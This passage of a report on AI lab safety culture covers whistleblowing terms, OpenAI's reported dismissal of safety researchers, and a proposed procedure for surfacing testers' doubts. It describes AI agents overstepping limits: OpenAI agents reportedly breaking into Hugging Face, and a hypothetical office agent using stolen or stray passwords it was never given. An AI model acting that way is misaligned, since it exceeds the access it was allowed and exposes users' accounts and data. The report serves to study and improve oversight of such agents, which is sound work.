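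Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take them. OpenAI said it had never done so. It removed the terms and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. The agreements applied to departing staff, but they could also affect current staff, since an engineer whose savings are mostly in OpenAI shares has to consider what could happen to those shares when she leaves.

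Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged this and said that anyone who had signed was free to say so and to raise safety concerns. Since that autumn the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has promised that no such clause will stop people from raising safety concerns in public or revealing that the clause exists. The policy also lets staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with protection against retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about that officer.

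These are better terms, but Anthropic's channel is easiest to use when staff can name a broken rule. Someone with only a hunch about how the office agent will behave on a customer's messier files can't do that. Confidentiality agreements also still apply, so an employee may be free to say that her company is reckless but not to publish the logs she would need to convince others.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

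Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

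Each of the three gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

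In a joint letter published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the news site The Information, which had reported on the subject in September. They wrote that colleagues had become "afraid to speak". They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify limiting outside auditors.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that all three employees had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's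 recommendations on outside assessors, monitoring and open discussion. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the violations it found, though employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. The three have an interest in saying they were punished for their safety work, but they published specific accounts that OpenAI could contradict. One of their fears has not come true so far. OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors in November, although it restricted Apollo's contact with staff.

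OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. In both disputes, the company and the researcher disagreed about what staff could share with outsiders who were trying to help.

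SB 53 would probably not resolve a disagreement like this. It protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. METR is not on that list, so an employee who talks to it depends on the company's permission, even if her concern is the kind the law was written for.

A lab has good reason to protect its trade secrets, but staff need to know what they may disclose before they speak. If the tester had to brief METR about the office agent, she might wonder whether she could mention two unconfirmed sightings. After October, she would probably ask her manager first, and if he was eager to launch, he might tell her to wait for more data.

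## How could a lab protect candour and still act on what it learns?

A manager who is eager to launch should not be the only person who decides what happens to a tester's doubts. A lab could give testers a second way to raise them, starting with an open discussion early in the project and ending with a written answer from the executive who decides on the release. No lab seems to have tried all seven steps of the procedure below. Large field studies support some of the steps, while others rest on little more than common sense.

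### Talk before there is a launch date

The first step is an open discussion of what could go wrong, perhaps a pre-mortem, before anyone has set a launch date. The team can still change the design then, and nobody has a schedule to defend. The team should also agree at this stage on how serious each kind of event would be, because Carlson and Pearo's experiments suggest that early judgements are less prone to distortion.

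Nobody seems to have published a test of whether product teams speak more freely without a launch date. A company racing its rivals may always have one in practice, because everybody assumes the product has to be out by summer. The list of hazards can also become outdated while the team builds something different, so somebody outside the team should keep it and bring it to every later review.

### Write first, talk second

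Once there is a model to test, reviewers privately write down how likely and severe they think each hazard is, along with any relevant facts their colleagues may not know. They do this before anyone speaks.

This step borrows from the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in two or more rounds without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, an organiser sends everyone the panel's estimates and reasons, and the panellists can revise their estimates. The median or average of the last round becomes the group's answer.

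Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments on the method. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They did better than a simple pooling of separate estimates in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. But Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group, so a lab need not follow its rules exactly.

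A later experiment was less favourable. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) had 227 students estimate the answers to ten factual questions, with 11 groups using each method. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, though Delphi beat ordinary meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. The students also preferred talking in person. However, written estimates should help most when people fear a manager or know something that their colleagues don't. The experiment tested neither condition, because the groups had no boss in the room and the questions were chosen so that no member was likely to have special knowledge.

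Experts making real decisions provide better evidence. The FDA asks committees of outside specialists for advice on its hardest applications. Until 2007, committee members voted one after another and explained their reasons as they voted. The agency then told them to vote simultaneously. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimates that about half of the panellists had been willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9 per cent of the votes cast in sequence did follow earlier votes in this way.

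*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compared 563 committee meetings from before and after the change. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from about 45 to 26 per cent, or to about 32 per cent after allowing for other differences between the meetings. The discussions before the votes also covered more varied topics, quieter members took a larger part, and members put more of their questions to each other by name. The paper's explanation is that people who can't wait to see how their colleagues vote have to find out beforehand what those colleagues know.

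The committees may also have given better advice. Under the old rule, 6 of the 70 drugs that they recommended and the FDA approved were later withdrawn or discontinued, compared with 5 of 145 under the new rule. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not become stricter. But only eleven drugs were withdrawn or discontinued, the newer drugs had been on sale for less time, and no committee kept the old rule for comparison.

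A secret ballot at the end of a meeting may not be enough. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined an FDA panel on heart devices whose members spoke in seating order. Those who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. A lab should therefore collect first estimates before the discussion as well as before the decision.

Many experts are willing to put numbers on AI risks in this way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. These figures summarise what the experts believe, and nobody can check them until 2030.

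The method can easily take too long. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a two-round study with nine security experts. For one type of ransomware attack alone, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and the process took weeks or months. A lab with three weeks before a release would have to limit itself to perhaps ten questions.

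If four reviewers think a failure very unlikely and the fifth has seen it happen, the median of their estimates hides the only one based on experience. The organiser therefore needs to pass on the highest and lowest estimates, and the reasons for them, along with the median.

### A neutral chair and a summary without names

In the third step, someone with no stake in the launch chairs a discussion of the estimates. The chair shows the estimates without names, asks first for the reasons behind the most extreme ones, and stops the product's leader from opening the discussion with a preference. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people planning trials of rare-disease treatments, similarly recommends anonymous charts to reduce the influence of seniority and reputation.

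The case for a neutral chair is mostly indirect and relies on Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's finding that people pay less attention to new facts once they know what others prefer. Hardly anyone at an AI company is neutral, because most staff hold shares, but a complete outsider may not notice when an engineer's answer makes no sense. A reasonable compromise is to have the meeting chaired by someone from another product team whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

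In the fourth step, the chair writes a summary that gives each hazard, the range of estimates, the evidence and any remaining disagreement, but leaves out who said what. Every reviewer reads the summary before the executives do and can object if it omits a point or makes one vaguer. Without this check, the summary would be another chance to soften the findings.

Removing identifying details may do little by itself to get people to speak up. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed garment workers in Bangladesh about abuse by their supervisors. Excusing some workers from naming their team or supervisor did not significantly increase the number who reported abuse. At a lab, colleagues may also recognise a reviewer from the evidence she cites, and a court may order the company to produce the original notes. The lab should promise only what it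 can deliver, which is that the decision-maker will not receive names and that nobody may use an estimate against its author.

### Hazards that cannot wait

A procedure that takes several weeks is dangerous if the model is already doing harm. The fifth step is therefore an emergency route that anyone can use without waiting for the estimates, the meeting or the summary. It should lead to a person on duty who can restrict the model immediately and who does not report to the product manager.

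No experiment seems to have tested how best to design such a route. OpenAI's staff must pause an activity if they can't dismiss a top-priority monitor alert within 30 minutes, and a lab could treat a warning from a person the same way. The pause should be short and easy to reverse, so that a false alarm does little harm.

People may still hesitate to call something an emergency, or may use the emergency route for every complaint until the person on duty stops taking reports seriously. The lab can reduce both problems by listing the triggers in advance, for example that a model has got around a restriction while connected to real accounts. An emergency report will often reveal who made it, so that person needs protection from punishment more than they need anonymity.

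### An answer to every finding

In the sixth step, the executive who decides on the release answers each finding in the summary in writing. The executive explains whether the lab will fix the problem, test it further or accept the risk, why, and what evidence would change their mind. The reviewers and the board committee responsible for safety see the answers.

The release can't go ahead until every finding has an answer, but any reasoned answer is enough. Reviewers therefore know that someone must deal with their work, but that a bad finding won't necessarily stop the launch. The US transport secretary must similarly answer the safety board's recommendations. Going by Lerner and Tetlock's review, the executive should learn about the rule before seeing the summary.

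An executive can satisfy the rule with empty phrases, such as a promise to keep monitoring a risk, so the board committee could make the executive redo any answer that doesn't address the evidence. Reviewers could also flood the executive with trivial findings, so the chair needs the authority to combine similar ones if their authors agree. If the executive repeatedly accepts serious risks for weak reasons, the procedure will create a clear record of those decisions but won't prevent them.

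### Keep score

The last step is to compare the estimates with what happened. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, show how this can work. They asked 76 people, some far more expert than others, to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish and the number of days with warm water. The participants worked in eight groups under code names. Each person gave a private best guess and a range, discussed the group's answers remotely and then gave a second private estimate.

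When the measurements came in, the researchers scored the estimates in three ways. Accuracy is how close a best guess comes to the truth. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often their ranges contain the truth, so ranges given with 80 per cent confidence should contain it on eight questions out of ten. Informativeness is how narrow the ranges are, which matters because anyone can capture the truth with a very wide one. Pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and both improved in the second round.

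A lab could use such scores to check whether an upcoming launch distorts estimates. If estimates made in the two weeks before a release are regularly too low, while earlier ones are about right, the launch date is probably affecting people's judgement. Few other records could show this, because a single optimistic estimate can look reasonable.

Scoring forecasts works badly for the worst hazards. A catastrophe estimated to have a 1 per cent chance will usually not happen, whether the estimate was good or bad. And if a warning leads to a repair that prevents the event, the person who gave the warning looks wrong. The lab should therefore score questions it can answer within months, such as how often a model will fail a planned test, and run that test on the unrepaired version too. It should also keep individual scores out of performance reviews, or forecasters will start giving whatever answer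 seems safest for them.

### How the password might travel

Suppose the team building the office agent follows all seven steps. In February, before there is a launch date, somebody suggests that the agent might get into things nobody gave it access to. This is only a guess, but the team agrees that using another person's password would be serious even once.

In May, fifty employees are using the agent on their real email. The tester sees it use a stolen password for the second time in about three hundred sessions, which matches a trigger on the emergency list. She calls the person on duty, who cuts off the agent's access to old messages within the hour. The product manager hears about it at the same time as everyone else.

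With only two sightings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one session in 1,200 to one in 40. A week later, five reviewers privately estimate how many sessions per thousand would involve a stray password if the agent worked on a typical customer's files. They then read each other's facts and reasons, discuss them, and estimate again.

| Reviewer | First estimate per 1,000 sessions | Second estimate per 1,000 sessions |
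|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.5 | 4 |
| Designer | 1 | 5 |
| Salesperson | 1 | 5 |
| Security specialist | 2 | 8 |
| Tester | 10 | 9 |
| **Median** | **1** | **5** |

Only the chair, who is on loan from another product team, can see who gave each figure. The chair asks for the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates. The engineer had thought the agent could not search archived mail. The salesperson's note about the payroll files makes the others take the consequences more seriously. In the draft summary, the chair writes that the agent "may access unexpected information". The tester objects, and the final version says that the agent uses other people's passwords.

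The executive answers that the agent will get only the messages it needs for each task. She moves the launch from 10 June to 1 July and requires ten thousand test sessions before then. She accepts the risk that the customer will be slow to reset stolen passwords, because the customer has agreed to a spending limit on its payroll account. In the tests, the agent uses a stray password in 67 sessions with the old access and 3 with the new.

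The old design's true rate was therefore about 6.7 per thousand. The tester had guessed too high and her colleagues too low, and the second median was closer than any of the first estimates. If the lab had used the first round's median, it would have underestimated the rate more than sixfold.

All of this depended on the tester giving her judgement in May. If she had waited for more data, none of the seven steps would have required her to speak.

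### A survey in which a "yes" proves nothing

A lab can find out roughly how many people are keeping quiet without learning who they are. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to do this in 1965. In one version, each person is asked whether they are keeping quiet and rolls a die in secret. They say "yes" on a one or a two, whatever the truth, and otherwise answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a given "yes" came from the person or from the die, but a researcher who knows the odds can estimate how many people are keeping quiet.

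Frightened people often ignore the die, however, and answer "no" when the roll requires "yes". The more people do this, the more incriminating the remaining "yes" answers become. Boudreau and colleagues therefore used what they call hard garbling, in which the survey system makes the random changes. It records every "yes" unchanged and turns a fixed share of the "no" answers into "yes".

The idea builds on the theory in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019). Its model has a principal who wants to stop misconduct, an agent who may be guilty of it, and a monitor who knows the truth. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal steps in. At a lab, the principal could be an executive, the agent a product manager, and the monitor a tester.

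To hear more from the tester, the executive has to react less predictably to what the tester reports. If the executive intervenes only after a complaint, the manager can infer from any intervention that the tester talked. Threatening her then takes him little effort, because he never has to carry out a threat that works. If the executive sometimes intervenes without a complaint, the manager learns less from each intervention, and carrying out his threat would mean sometimes punishing people who had said nothing.

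Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that employs more than 25,000 people. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two of its plants, outside working hours, and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers, chosen at random, had their answers recorded unchanged. For the others, the system changed 20 per cent of "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewers explained this beforehand.

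| Type of abuse | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase in reports with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harm | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

After the researchers subtracted the artificial "yes" answers, garbling had increased reports by between four and five per hundred workers in each case.

The workers seem to have understood the protection. The interviewers also asked everyone a fourth sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers who had heard the explanation of garbling gave similar answers to those who had not, which suggests that the explanation didn't merely make people more trusting. About 9 per cent got at least one question about the method wrong, but the effect remained large even when the researchers counted all of those people's answers as "no".

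The method still requires people to trust whoever runs it. The researchers had to discard about a hundred interviews because one interviewer had not followed the recording procedure. They also assumed that nobody falsely accused a supervisor. At an AI lab, someone who wanted to stop a launch for other reasons could invent a concern, and garbling would protect them too.

### The arithmetic for a lab

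Suppose a lab asks 200 staff whether they hold a serious concern about safety that they have not reported. Each "no" has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a "yes". The system records 72 "yes" answers, or 36 per cent. If nobody had a concern, about 20 per cent would still be "yes", so the lab subtracts those and divides by the share of "no" answers that it leaves alone:

estimated true share = (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.20

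About 40 people therefore have an unreported concern. The other 160 answered "no", and the system changed about 32 of their answers to "yes", which gives the total of 72. If the 200 are a random sample of a larger staff, the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 200) / 0.80, or about 4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 12 and 28 per cent.

A manager who obtained the list of recorded answers would learn little about any one person. About 40 of the 72 people marked "yes" meant it, so the probability that a given "yes" is genuine is 0.20 / 0.36, or 0.56. This protection is limited, because someone marked "yes" is still much more likely to have a concern than someone marked "no", who certainly doesn't have one to report.

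The lab can get a more precise estimate by choosing exactly 40 of the 200 survey forms in advance and recording "yes" on those whatever people answer. It then doesn't have to guess how many forms the system changed, so the standard error falls to about 3 points. Boudreau and colleagues used a similar method within production teams, but warn that it protects people less if the answers leak.

### When only one person knows

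The survey fails if only the tester knows about the password. With one real "yes" among 200 people, the lab should expect 40.8 recorded "yes" answers, compared with 40 if there were none. The random changes alone typically move that total up or down by five or six, so the lab couldn't detect her answer.

If the lab sets exactly 40 forms to "yes" in advance, a total of 41 would show that somebody had answered "yes". But it would not show who answered or what the concern was, and one person pressing the wrong button would produce the same result. A lab could use such a survey to learn whether its normal channels are working, but not to find a particular hazard.

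Random inspections are more useful here, and they follow from the same theory. Suppose a lab has 20 product teams and thoroughly inspects every team it has received a confidential warning about, plus a random fifth of the others. If only the tester has sent a warning, the lab will inspect about five teams. From an inspection of his team, her manager could infer only a roughly one-in-five chance that someone on it had spoken. The inspectors would know what to look for and could find the password in the logs themselves.

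The lab has to run about four inspections that nobody asked for, though these might find something too. Inspectors need to follow the same routine with every team, because going straight to the password on the first morning would reveal that someone had told them about it. This arrangement also doesn't help when a tester keeps quiet because she likes her colleagues or because she thinks two sightings are too few to mention.

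### An experiment on launch dates

A lab could use records from its older models to test whether a launch date affects its reviewers. It would prepare ten packets of session logs, five with a fault that the lab discovered only later and five with no known fault. Forty reviewers who had not worked on those models would read all ten and list any hazards they found.

For each reviewer, a computer would randomly choose five of the ten packets to include a note saying that the model was due for release a few days after the original review. The other five would give no date. Every packet would also include irrelevant details that varied, such as the size of the first customer, to make the purpose harder to guess. Since each person would read both kinds, a naturally cautious reviewer would not bias the result.

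The lab would record how often reviewers found the real faults, how serious they thought those faults were, and how many false alarms they raised. It needs to track false alarms because a reviewer who calls everything dangerous will find every fault. Suppose reviewers find a fault 60 per cent of the time without a date and 45 per cent of the time with one. The lab would need roughly 170 readings of faulty packets in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Forty reviewers would provide only about 100, so two or three labs would have to take part, or each reviewer would need to read more packets.

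Dates that have already passed put nobody under real pressure. A second version could use models the lab is about to release. The reviewers would be outside contractors, since employees would already know the launch date. The lab would tell half of the contractors the date and ask all of them for two assessments. They would send the first to an independent statistician, who would never show it to the lab with a name attached, and sign the second for the executive in charge.

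If contractors who knew the date gave lower estimates even in private, the date would have changed what they noticed or how they interpreted it, which would be a reason to hide it from reviewers. If their private estimates matched the other group's but their signed ones were lower, they would have softened what they said, which would be a reason to protect their identities. The statistician would have to report any urgent hazard at once, even if that spoiled the comparison.

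The reviewers who knew the date might also do better because the deadline made them concentrate, in which case hiding it would make the reviews worse. Each lab releases only a few major models a year, so one company would need a long time to tell these possibilities apart. Several labs could get an answer sooner by agreeing on the same design before they started and publishing the results whatever they were.
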